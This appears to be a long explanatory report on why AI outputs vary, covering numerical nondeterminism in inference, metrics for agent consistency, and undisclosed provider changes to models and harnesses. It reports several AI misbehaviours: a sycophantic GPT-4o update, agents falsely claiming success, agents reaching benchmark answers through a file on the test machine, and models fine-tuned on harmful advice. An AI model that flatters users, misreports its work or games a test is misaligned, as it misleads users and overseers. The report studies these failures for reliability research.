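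All 1,000 Feynman completions were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Further splits over the next 900 tokens produced the 80 versions.

Queens is in New York City, so that difference is harmless, as many are. Yuan and colleagues tested whether such differences can also change the number of right answers. They ran four models of seven or eight billion weights with greedy decoding under 12 set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two numbers of GPUs and three batch sizes. On a set of competition mathematics problems from 2024, the standard deviation in accuracy across the set-ups was 9.15 percentage points for a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and 1.71 points for an ordinary model of similar size, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The reasoning model writes thousands of tokens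 before it answers, and the length of its responses to a given problem varied by about 9,000 tokens.

The 9-point figure overstates what most users would notice. The test has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's accuracy varied by only about 1 point. But averages hide changes in individual answers. On those 500 problems, more than 90% of the responses diverged at some point between set-ups. Presumably some wrong answers became right and some right ones became wrong, which leaves a benchmark score nearly unchanged but could matter a great deal to an individual patient.

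When a single token differs between runs, an agent can take a different action. Hydari and Iqbal describe a customer-support agent that checks an account in one run and passes the case to a human in another. Researchers have begun to score agents on how consistently they act.

### Making the arithmetic repeatable

Greater numerical precision makes flips rarer. When Yuan and colleagues switched to FP32, a 32-bit format, only 2.2% of responses to the 500 problems diverged, but memory use and running time doubled. Their compromise, LayerCast, stores weights in 16 bits and calculates in 32. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32 and keeps divergence below 3.4%.

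Thinking Machines Lab removed the effect of batch size by writing batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order however many requests are in the batch. With these kernels, all 1,000 Feynman completions were identical. In Zhao and colleagues' illustration, such a kernel would always compute (a + b) + (c + d), even when adding from left to right would be faster.

This fix slows the model down because it gives up the faster method. In Thinking Machines Lab's own speed test, 1,000 short requests to a small model took 26 seconds normally, 55 seconds with the first version of the kernels and 42 seconds after some improvement. Developers soon built the fix into SGLang and vLLM, two widely used programs for running language models. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% and recommends the deterministic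 mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. Zhao and colleagues, working with much larger models, found that batch-invariant kernels cut the number of tokens a server could produce by up to 74%.

Gond and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research, objected that this slowdown affects every customer even if only one needs repeatable answers. In their test, SGLang produced 931 tokens a second for 11 ordinary requests. When one of the 11 required a deterministic answer, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and output fell by 56%, to about 415 tokens a second.

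Their alternative, LLM-42, relies on the fact that flips are rare. It works in three steps:

1. Decode. The server generates a run of tokens, for example 32, with the usual fast kernels and whatever batch is present.
2. Verify. The same model goes over those tokens again in a block of fixed size, so that the additions always happen in the same order. Checking a block at once is far cheaper than generating it token by token.
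3. Roll back. The server keeps the tokens up to the first mismatch, replaces the mismatched token with the verifier's choice, discards the rest and resumes from there.

The user sees only verified tokens. The server also overwrites the intermediate results it stored during the fast pass, because their rounding errors could affect later tokens. Every check yields at least one new token, so the process cannot get stuck. When one of 11 requests had to be deterministic, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens a second, within 3% of normal speed. When every request had to be deterministic, the server recomputed 0.3% of tokens on chatbot conversations and 11% on long scientific papers. Checking larger blocks is more efficient but wastes more work after a mismatch, so LLM-42 checks small blocks from several requests together. These results come from one model with eight billion weights.

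Other approaches are also reducing the overhead. Zhao and colleagues' CoRun system keeps the fast kernels and pads each batch to a fixed size with dummy entries, which raised output by 15% to 324% over batch-invariant kernels. DeepSeek built batch-invariant kernels into its training and serving software, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the overhead as minimal. *Detent* (2026) presents a system that makes the choice of kernel independent of the batch, and its subtitle gives the speed as "near-stock".

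Whether the existing modes give identical scores depends on the model. Qin and colleagues compared models' raw scores bit by bit while varying the batch size, how the prompt was split into chunks, and whether stored results were reused. For a Llama model, vLLM's batch-invariant mode passed every comparison. For Google's Gemma3-4B, both vLLM's mode and SGLang's failed some comparisons of every kind. In one set-up, scores matched in 193 of 296 comparisons across batch sizes with vLLM's mode on, and in 70 with it off. Scores can differ without changing any words in the answer, and vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes the feature as still in beta and does not list Gemma 3 among the tested models. Qin and colleagues also built their own engine and proved mathematically that these variations cannot affect its scores. It passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models, but it is slower than vLLM or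 SGLang in default mode.

A clinic that rents its summariser can't turn on any of these modes, because whoever runs the server has to do it.

### Whether answers should be repeatable

Thinking Machines Lab treats the variation as a fault that engineers should fix, and rejects the excuse that a little more randomness is harmless in an already probabilistic system. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) disagree in *Stochastic CHAOS*, arguing that a language model represents a distribution of possible answers, and that reducing it to one answer per prompt hides what the model can do and how it can fail. For instance, sampling several solutions to a mathematics problem and taking the most common result often beats a single greedy attempt.

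The most persuasive argument concerns safety testing. Suppose a model gives a dangerous reply to a certain prompt once in 200 draws. A tester using greedy decoding would probably never see it, however often they repeated the prompt, while 300 random draws would have a 78% chance of producing it at least once. If the company then releases the product with sampling on, some users will receive the dangerous reply.

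Their experiments are less convincing. In one, they gave 17 models four standard language tasks, in the original wording and in reworded forms, and compared a single greedy answer with a majority vote among ten sampled answers. With voting, Claude's accuracy on the reworded tasks was 85% to 91% of its accuracy on the originals, depending on the task. With greedy decoding, it was 79% to 82%. But the gain may come from voting among ten answers, so comparing the greedy answer with a single sampled answer would have shown more about the value of randomness.

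Greedy decoding is also a separate choice from the determinism that the engineers want, though Joshi and colleagues treat them as the same. LMSYS and vLLM both support sampling with a fixed seed in their deterministic modes. A tester could draw 300 answers with 300 different seeds, find the dangerous one, and reproduce it the next day for the engineers to study. This keeps the variety that Joshi and colleagues value and removes only the variation that depends on server traffic.

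Few people defend that part. Joshi and colleagues accept that deterministic modes are indispensable for debugging and regression testing (rerunning a fixed set of cases after a change), but they prefer to aim for a stable distribution of answers, in which the variation reflects the model's real uncertainty instead of numerical noise. Rounding flips tend to occur where the leading options are almost equally probable, but their frequency also depends on the load. The remaining disagreement is mainly about defaults and overhead. Gond and colleagues make determinism an option for each request, which seems the most sensible answer, since a person who wants ideas for a story has no reason to accept the overhead.

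Joshi and colleagues distinguish identical output from semantic stability, in which the wording may vary but the meaning does not. The clinic mostly needs semantic stability. One summary can say "penicillin allergy" and another "allergic to penicillin", as long as none leaves the allergy out.

### The limits of a repeatable answer

A system can give the same wrong answer every time. Qin and colleagues state that a system can meet their definition of determinism and still produce output that differs from what the model should compute. Even a perfect computation can yield a bad summary. If "Discharged" had scored 2 and "Allergic" 1, greedy decoding would omit the allergy every time. Sampling at a temperature of 0.7 would include it in about one summary in five, so a second run might expose the fault.

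Determinism also guarantees the same answer only for identical requests, and outside of tests the clinic hardly ever sends the same note twice. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) compares exact repeats with slightly altered prompts, all at temperature zero. Altering the prompts raised the share of runs with distinct outputs from about 24% to 57% for GPT-4o-mini, and from 9% to 27% for a small Llama model. Batch-invariant kernels would remove the variation among exact repeats but not the effect of new wording. Two doctors who describe the same patient in different words could still get summaries that emphasise different details, even if each summary were perfectly repeatable.

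Determinism has a narrower practical benefit. With a deterministic system and a record of the exact input and settings, the vendor could reproduce the summary that left out the penicillin, look for the cause and confirm that a correction works on that note. But this works only while the system stays the same. Zhao and colleagues exclude changes of hardware, kernel version and number format from their guarantee, and new weights would end it too. If the provider replaces the model before the vendor investigates, rerunning the note may produce a good summary, and the vendor will have to work out whether the update fixed the fault or whether it now affects other notes instead.

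## Measuring whether an AI agent performs the same way each time

A clinic that rents its AI system cannot make the system repeatable, but it can run the same task several times and count the successes. Repeated testing matters more for agents than for summarisers, because agents change records as well as describing them. Suppose two vendors offer the clinic an agent for booking follow-up appointments, and each agent completes 50% of the same set of awkward test bookings. The first agent always succeeds when a booking involves one department and always fails when it involves two on the same day. The second succeeds about half the time on every booking. As with the summariser, the clinic can work around the first agent's failures because they are predictable, but it cannot work around the second's.

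### What an average hides

Two measures tell these agents apart. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs of a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If the agent's chance of success on a task is p and the runs are independent, then

- pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k
- pass^k = p^k

and a benchmark reports the average of each over its tasks. For the first booking agent, both measures stay at 50% however large k is. For the second, pass@10 is 99.9% and pass^10 is 0.1%.

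An agent's average success rate does not show how consistently it performs. An agent that averages 90% across tasks can have a pass^10, the average chance of completing a task ten times in a row, anywhere from about 35% to 90%. It is 35% (0.9^10) if the agent succeeds 90% of the time on every task, and 90% if the agent always solves nine tasks in ten and never solves the tenth.

Real models differ in the same way. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran 18 models on 507 office tasks, such as refunding an order or updating an insurance claim. Each model attempted each task 20 times, and software checked whether the database ended up in the right state. Four of the models did as follows:

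| Model | Average success | Tasks solved at least once in 20 runs | Tasks solved in all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 45.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 13.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.4% | 7.5% |

The average scores of GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 are one point apart, but GPT-6 Astra had more than three times as many tasks that it solved on every run. Kimi-K3 solved nearly every task at least once. Li and colleagues report a pass^20 of 17.6% for Kimi-K3, slightly above the share of tasks it solved on every run, because their estimator gives partial credit to a task solved 19 times out of 20. Some of the variation may also come from the simulated customers, because the language model that plays them can word its replies differently each time.

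A high pass@k is useful when someone can recognise a success and discard the failures, as a programmer can by running tests on several versions of a program. The clinic would find this harder. Li and colleagues found that 81% of nearly 80,000 failed runs by 12 models ended cleanly after the agent had changed a record, so the conversation looked like a completed job. In 43% of the failures, the agent had made an unwanted change. The benchmark restores the database before each new attempt, but a clinic that tried again might book one patient twice.

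One argument for keeping the average success rate as the main figure is that users want a task done without having to ask again. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) treats success on a single attempt as a central measure for this reason. If the clinic makes 1,000 different bookings once each, the expected number of failures depends only on the average. But consistency determines how far the clinic can work around those failures.

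### Scoring consistency task by task

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton turn the difference between the two booking agents into a score called outcome consistency. In the version they published at the ICML conference in 2026, it is the average over all tasks of

(2p − 1)²,

where p is now the share of a task's runs that succeeded. The formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 1/4 when p is one half. Dividing the variance by this maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)². Five successes in five runs score 1, and so do five failures. Four successes score 0.36, and three score 0.04.

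A task that the agent solves half the time should score 0, but with five runs it scores 0.2 on average. Five runs of such a task have 32 equally likely outcomes. Two are unanimous and score 1, ten split four to one and score 0.36, and twenty split three to two and score 0.04. The expected score for such a task is 1 divided by the number of runs, so it would be 0.05 with twenty runs. Scores from studies with different numbers of runs are therefore not directly comparable.

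An earlier preprint of the study reported outcome-consistency scores that were too low because its formula overstated the spread of results, as Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains. Any task whose runs did not all succeed or all fail got a negative score, which the software then set to zero. For example, a task with four successes in five runs scored 0 instead of 0.36.

An agent can still get a high corrected score by failing every time. The least accurate of the 15 agents on the tracker succeeds in only 16.7% of runs, but its outcome consistency of 0.80 is the fifth highest. A developer could raise an agent's score by making it give up on every task it solves half the time, which would raise its score on those tasks from about 0 to 1. Rabanser and colleagues warn that developers can game such metrics without fixing the underlying faults. A buyer who checks both accuracy and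 consistency would at least notice this trick, because accuracy would fall.

### Twelve measures and two years of models

Outcome consistency is one of twelve metrics in the Princeton study. Rabanser and colleagues borrowed the main categories from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill:

- Consistency covers whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take those actions in the same order, and need similar amounts of time and money.
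- Robustness is the share of its success rate that an agent keeps when users rephrase requests, when tools fail, or when data arrive in a different format.
- Predictability covers whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate (calibration) and whether it is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails (discrimination). A third metric, the Brier score, combines the two.
- Safety covers how often the agent breaks a rule and how much harm the violations could do.

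The team tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026, using two benchmarks. GAIA supplied 165 questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, agents serve simulated airline customers. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the team used the remaining 26. Each agent attempted each task five times, at temperature zero where the provider allowed it. The reasoning models kept their default settings, so some of their variation may come from ordinary sampling.

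Accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of releases, but overall reliability rose only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Calibration and safety improved noticeably, while consistency barely improved. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task, so their runs can vary more. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action each time but in a different order. One successful run is therefore a poor guide to the steps the agent will take in the next, which matters for a clinic that has to audit its bookings.

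A different route is not always a fault. An agent that can try several routes may cope better with an unexpected obstacle, and a brainstorming tool that offered the same ideas every time would be useless. Rabanser and colleagues therefore let users of their framework leave out measures that do not suit their purpose. The clinic could ignore the order in which an agent looks up calendars, as long as the agent checks the patient's identity before changing anything.

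The comparison between accuracy and reliability also depends on how the researchers constructed the scales. On the tracker, which averages the two benchmarks, accuracy ranges from 17% to 80% across the 15 agents, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Overall reliability is the mean of the consistency, predictability and robustness scores, and nearly every agent scores above 0.84 on robustness, which leaves that score little room to rise. The results for separate metrics are more informative, and they also show little progress on consistency.

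Another objection is that better models will make measuring consistency unnecessary, since an agent that never fails is also perfectly consistent. The tracker partly supports this, since the four most accurate agents, which succeed 75% to 80% of the time, also have the four highest scores for outcome consistency. Rabanser and colleagues reply that the argument holds only when accuracy is nearly perfect, and that agents are still far from that on realistic tasks. Frequent use also requires very high accuracy, since an agent that succeeds 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of completing 100 runs without a failure.

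The team acknowledges that two benchmarks are a small base for conclusions about agents in general, and it tried only one set of supporting software on each. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 gives the model a consistency score of 0.61 on one benchmark and 0.84 on the other, so a clinic could not learn much from either figure about how consistently the model would handle appointments. While preparing the final version of its paper, the team also found that agents could reach GAIA's answers in a file on the test machine and on websites that host copies of the questions. An agent that looked up the answer each time would seem both accurate and consistent. The team blocked these routes before publishing.

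### Rephrased requests and failing tools

People word the same request differently, so Rabanser and colleagues tested how much wording affects an agent's success. They had GPT-4o write five new versions of each task in the style of hurried users, with typos, abbreviations and unfinished sentences. They then divided each agent's success rate on the new versions by its rate on the originals. The resulting scores on the tracker range from 0.76 to 0.96, so the most sensitive agent lost about a quarter of its successes. Most of the leading models scored well on τ-bench, but several scored much lower on GAIA. An airline agent has few valid ways to change a booking, so it usually ends up with the right one. On an open-ended question, a small difference in interpretation can lead an agent to different websites, and the error can grow as it continues.

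Some of the new wordings changed the task as well as the style. One original question asked for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A rewritten version asked for the population of Paris, which saves the agent a step. The score is also a ratio of two averages, so it can miss changes in individual tasks. If new wording makes ten tasks fail and ten others succeed, the agent still scores a perfect 1, although it was not robust on any of those twenty tasks.

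Most agents had near-perfect scores when tools failed, but the test was mild. The software introduced a fault, such as a timeout or a server error, in 20% of tool calls. According to the published pseudocode, it then retried the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery, before passing any error to the agent. By these figures, the retries clear about nine in ten faults, so errors reach the agent in only about 2% of its calls.

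*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) reports a harsher test, which compares ordinary tasks with versions of the same tasks that have hazards in the environment. The success rate of the five best models fell from 92.9% on the ordinary tasks to 46.3% on the hazardous ones. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on the ordinary tasks and first on the hazardous ones, so the ordinary ranking was a poor guide to performance under hazards. For each of the 13 models that made four attempts, more of the loss came from tasks the model no longer solved at all than from tasks it solved only sometimes. Outcome consistency would not detect the first kind of loss, because a task that goes from five successes to five failures scores 1 both times, so the clinic would have to measure robustness separately.

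### Whether an agent can tell when it has failed

Inconsistency would do less harm if an agent could identify which of its results need checking. Rabanser and colleagues asked the agent after each task to rate its confidence, from 0 to 100, that it had succeeded. These ratings match actual success rates more closely in recent models, especially Claude models, than in older ones. But an agent that succeeds 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, and its ratings don't help staff find the 20% of tasks it failed. Finding those failures requires discrimination, the ability to give successes higher ratings than failures. Discrimination has improved in recent models on τ-bench but not noticeably on GAIA. Even on τ-bench, most agents' confidence was no better than chance for choosing which results to accept, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did somewhat better.

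An agent's closing message can mislead as well. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) examined runs on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks. They compared each agent's final message with the result of rerunning the benchmark's own grading program on the agent's saved work. Across 97 tasks, the number of false claims of success ranged from 17 for Claude Opus 5 to 55 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. About half of Sonnet 4.6's were exaggerations with no specific defect behind them, such as a claim that every check had passed when the agent's own numbers fell short. The method cannot show what an agent "knew", so these false claims were not necessarily deliberate lies. Either way, a message saying "appointment booked" would not be enough reason for the clinic to skip the check.

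### Where the variation comes from

Rounding and sampling make a model's words vary, but an agent's behaviour can also vary because its surroundings change and its instructions are loosely worded. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes using OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate ordinary desktop software by clicking and typing. One strong agent, built on GPT-5, solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten runs but only about 36% in all ten.

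The researchers first removed the randomness inside three small open models by using temperature zero and arithmetic that does not depend on the batch. The share of tasks solved on all three runs rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for a Qwen model. Even then, results varied between runs. UI-TARS succeeded on 29.0% of single runs, compared with the 20.5% of tasks it solved all three times. The remaining differences presumably came from the computer the agent was operating, where, for example, a window may open a moment later than before. In a separate test, cosmetic changes to the screen lowered the share of tasks Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved on all three runs from 61.2% to 55.7%. GPT-5 and Kimi showed no statistically significant change.

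Clearer instructions helped more reliably. A request to "tidy up the medicines list" could mean sorting it or deleting old prescriptions, and an agent may choose differently each time. When the researchers rewrote the tasks to spell out what counted as success, GPT-5's three-run figure rose from 45.4% to 57.6%, Claude's from 61.2% to 67.3% and Kimi's from 35.7% to 38.2%. They took the extra detail from the benchmark's grading programs, so the gain might be smaller for a busy receptionist writing her own instructions. But she knows whether she wants the list sorted or old prescriptions deleted, and the clinic can write that down once for all its staff.

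An agent may also choose a different strategy each time, and some strategies work more often than others. Giving an agent a fixed plan makes it more reliable only if the plan works well for that agent. Reusing one fixed plan did not consistently help the three small models. When the researchers refined the plans over two rounds, GPT-5's three-run figure rose further, from 57.6% to 65.1%, but Claude's fell from 67.3% to 66.2%.

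### Repeated runs of newer models

Models released since the Princeton study are more capable, but their results still vary from run to run. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 100 programming tasks in large, unfamiliar codebases, with five runs of each task. The team chose tasks that are hard for current models. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average score, 67.3%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 63.7%, a gap that could be due to chance. Opus earned full marks at least once on 47 tasks, but on all five runs for only 9. GPT-6 Astra earned them at least once on 36 tasks, and on all five runs for 15. A programmer who can test several attempts and keep the best might prefer Opus, while someone who needs the first attempt to work might prefer GPT-6 Astra.

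Claude Fable 5.1's overall score varied less from one round of 100 tasks to the next than any other model's, but its scores on individual tasks varied the most. Their typical standard deviation between runs was 17 points, compared with 7 for GPT-6 Astra. Good and bad runs cancelled out across the benchmark, so the steady average concealed this variation. The variation would still matter to the clinic's patients, because an extra success on one patient's booking does not make up for a failure on another's.

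Sediqin and colleagues also looked at five runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6 on each of 87 professional tasks. The model passed 24 tasks at least once, but only 12 every time. The researchers also examined public results from five newer models on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out through a computer's command line. The models passed on the first of five runs in 180 cases, and in 68 of these at least one later run failed. For Claude Fable 5.1, at least one later run failed in 21 of 43 such cases, and for Claude Opus 5.5, in 13 of 47. A single successful demonstration by a vendor shows the clinic that the agent can do a task, but not that it will usually succeed.

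Five runs per task are enough to reveal inconsistency but too few to measure it precisely. In Sediqin and colleagues' first set of runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the result varied between pass, partial credit and fail on 22 of the 87 tasks. When they repeated 50 of those tasks in the same configuration, the result varied on 23. They conclude that any verdict based on five runs is only a sample. Chance may explain the whole difference, but so could a change in the system behind the model's name between the two sets of runs, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which.

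## What providers change while the product name stays the same

Outsiders can rarely tell from test scores alone whether a system has changed, so the most detailed evidence comes from the companies that run these systems. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published accounts of changes that drew enough complaints to require an explanation. These cases are a biased sample, because few people would complain about a change that made every summary slightly worse, and the provider might never investigate it. Still, they show that providers can change any layer of a system, from the weights to a single sentence in the system prompt, while keeping the same product name.

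### New weights under an old name

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI replaced the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT with a newly trained one and kept the name. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, stoked their anger and encouraged rash decisions. OpenAI explained the episode a week later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

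The cause was in a late stage of training, in which a model produces answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI had added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal could favour agreement, because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal and several other changes had each looked beneficial separately, but together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

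The new version scored well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but no launch test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI trusted the figures over the testers. By Sunday 27 April the company could see something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

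This fault took only three days to find because flattery is easy to recognise. A doctor reading a summary that omits a patient's allergy would have no reason to suspect the omission. OpenAI had not actively announced the update because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it admitted that it had put too little information in its release notes. It promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, to let volunteers try some versions first, and to announce even subtle changes.

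OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a safety report on that August's updates, includes scores for GPT-5.5 Instant, an earlier ChatGPT model, at launch and after updates in May and June. The figures below are the percentage of its answers that broke none of OpenAI's content rules in tests using deliberately difficult prompts.

| Topic | At launch | May update | June update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gore | 60.4 | 79.7 | 82.7 |
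| Self-harm | 84.4 | 87.5 | 93.7 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 82.9 | 99.1 | 93.9 |
| Hate | 100 | 100 | 96.5 |

The model became safer on most topics, but the June update seems to have reversed part of May's improvement on sexual content involving minors. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since OpenAI notes that the results vary somewhat and reports no significance test for the changes between May and June. The company also tested the model without ChatGPT's filters, so the scores reflect the weights more closely than they reflect what users saw.

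In August the name GPT-5.6 Sol referred to two models at once. Subscribers chatting in ChatGPT got a new version, while people using ChatGPT Work or OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, still had the one from July. OpenAI tells them apart by month. If a doctor at another hospital recommended GPT-5.6 Sol to the clinic, the clinic would need to ask which product she had used it in.

Published scores can become outdated in the same way. In a report published before the general release of GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it keeps revising its models, so its scores for older models come from recent snapshots and may differ from those in earlier reports.

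### Faults in the software that runs the model

Answers can also get worse while the weights stay the same. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic described three faults in its serving software that overlapped in August and early September 2025.

The first began on 5 August, when the software started sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for a forthcoming version with a longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic across its servers raised the share, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it reached 16%. The software tended to keep sending a user to the same kind of server, so some people got repeated bad answers while others noticed nothing. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent,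 had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

The second fault, a configuration error on 25 August, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some users who asked questions in English got answers containing Thai or Chinese characters, and some programmers got code with obvious mistakes.

The third bug came from new code for choosing tokens, which Anthropic also released on 25 August. The code exposed a hidden fault in the compiler, the program that translates a model's arithmetic into instructions for the chip. Some steps used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so they could give different results for which token was most probable, and the software sometimes discarded the most probable token. Whether the fault appeared depended on the batch size and on whether engineers had switched on debugging tools, so the same prompt could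 fail once and work the next time.

Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September, a month after the first fault began, although the correction took longer to reach every platform. It undid the other two changes between 2 and 12 September. Its evaluations had missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, which leaves the final score unchanged. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations users were complaining about. Anthropic promised to make its evaluations more sensitive and to run them continuously on the systems customers use. It also replaced a fast approximate method of finding the most probable tokens with an exact one, which is slightly less efficient.

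The company stated that it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load. It may never do so intentionally, but users whose requests went to the wrong server still got worse answers. Pinning a snapshot would not have helped them, because the servers were already running the correct weights.

### Settings, memory and a line in the prompt

Claude Code again performed poorly for a time in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the problem to three changes in the harness around the model.

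| Period | What changed | Who was exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | The default reasoning effort fell from high to medium | Users of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 who kept the default |
| 26 March to 10 April | The harness kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning | Users of those models who returned to a session after more than an hour |
| 16 to 20 April | The system prompt set new word limits | Users of those models and of Opus 4.7 |

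In the first change, Anthropic deliberately lowered Claude Code's default effort setting from high to medium. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In the company's tests, medium effort was much faster but gave slightly worse results on most tasks. A message in the product explained the new default. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people left it unchanged, and after five weeks the company restored the higher default.

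The second change was a memory optimisation with a bug in it. Claude Code normally sends the model its earlier reasoning along with the rest of the conversation, so that the model has a record of why it made each edit. To save work, Anthropic stores the processed form of a recent conversation for a while. Resuming a session after that stored copy has expired takes more computation, so the company decided to drop the old reasoning once, when a user came back after an hour away. The bug made Claude Code drop it again at every later turn. The model had less and less record of what it had been doing, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. Because of the missing text, new requests also no longer matched the stored copy, which Anthropic believes is why some people used up their allowances faster than expected.

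The third change was an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 unless a task needed more detail. It was meant to make Opus 4.7 less wordy. Several weeks of internal testing had found no harm. During the later investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The engineers withdrew the instruction four days after its release.

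These changes looked like random decline because they reached different people at different times. A programmer who had chosen high effort and never left a session idle would have noticed nothing until 16 April. A colleague who kept the default and often left sessions idle would have had a worse tool from 4 March, an even worse one from 26 March, a normal one for six days from 10 April, and then a worse one again. Customers who used the same models directly through the API had no problem, so people comparing notes on a forum would have disagreed about the symptoms, the dates and whether anything had changed.

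Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but at first could not distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback. Neither its evaluations nor its staff's use reproduced the problems. The memory bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of automated test. Two unrelated experiments then hid it from the investigators, who took more than a week to find the cause. One experiment ran only on internal servers, and the other changed how the program displayed the model's thinking.

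Some customers normally worked in stale sessions, which Anthropic describes as a corner case. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes a widely read AI blog, had 11 such sessions open when he read the company's account, and estimated that he spent more time in old sessions than in new ones. He concluded that the complaints were well founded and that the models were not to blame.

Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use the exact version that the public gets. It also said it would run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and would gradually release changes that might reduce quality, after a trial period. Opus 4.7 found the memory bug when given the faulty code and the surrounding code it needed for context, but Opus 4.6 did not. These measures are sensible for known kinds of fault, but a broader set of tests still covers only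 what someone thought to include, as OpenAI had found with sycophancy.

How a harness handles memory can greatly affect a model's performance. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored poorly on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that a player has to work out by trial and error. Its score tripled once the harness kept the model's earlier reasoning and used compaction, which condenses older parts of a long session to make room for new ones. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but with these settings GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six. Such settings would probably matter much less for a summariser that handles each note in a single step than for an agent that works for hours.

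Providers change these settings too. OpenAI cut the default context window for GPT-5.6 in Codex from 372,000 tokens to 272,000 without explaining why, and developers learned of it from a change to the program's code. Some worried that Codex would now condense long sessions sooner and lose details, while others expected little effect. The effect probably depends on the size of the project.

### How long the model thinks

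A provider can save computing power on every request by shortening the model's reasoning, without changing how the product looks on the screen. On 12 July 2026 Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI announced changes that would make GPT-5.6 Sol more efficient "across the board", so that customers would use up their allowances more slowly. In the post, which Willison reproduces, Sottiaux promised to give figures for the exact effect later but did not say what OpenAI was changing. Better serving software could save computing power without changing the answers, while a smaller reasoning budget might make some answers worse. A customer who watched only her allowance could not have told which of these changes OpenAI had made.

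The reasoning setting also affects what a test result means. OpenAI ran the safety tests in its August report at the lowest setting available in the product, because that covers the vast majority of use. It ran its tests for dangerous capabilities at the highest setting, which shows the most the model can do. Both choices are suitable, but they make scores for GPT-5.6 Sol hard to compare, because the model may have had far more time to reason in one test than in another.

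Reducing how much a model reasons can change its behaviour as well as its accuracy. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained copies of a small reasoning model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice that was partly or wholly harmful. He then asked the copies unrelated questions, such as whether they would take resources they did not need. With reasoning switched on, copies trained on advice that was up to three-quarters harmful behaved like a copy trained only on correct advice. With reasoning switched off, the same weights gave worse answers as the share of harmful advice in their training rose, a shift that a few hundred tokens of reasoning had mostly hidden.

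Kaplan caused this damage deliberately in one small model, and commercial models may respond differently. But the experiment shows that safety test results obtained with reasoning on may not hold for the same weights with reasoning off. If a provider shortened the summariser's thinking to save money, the clinic would have reason to repeat its checks for harmful advice as well as for omissions.

### Safeguards that weaken an answer without notice

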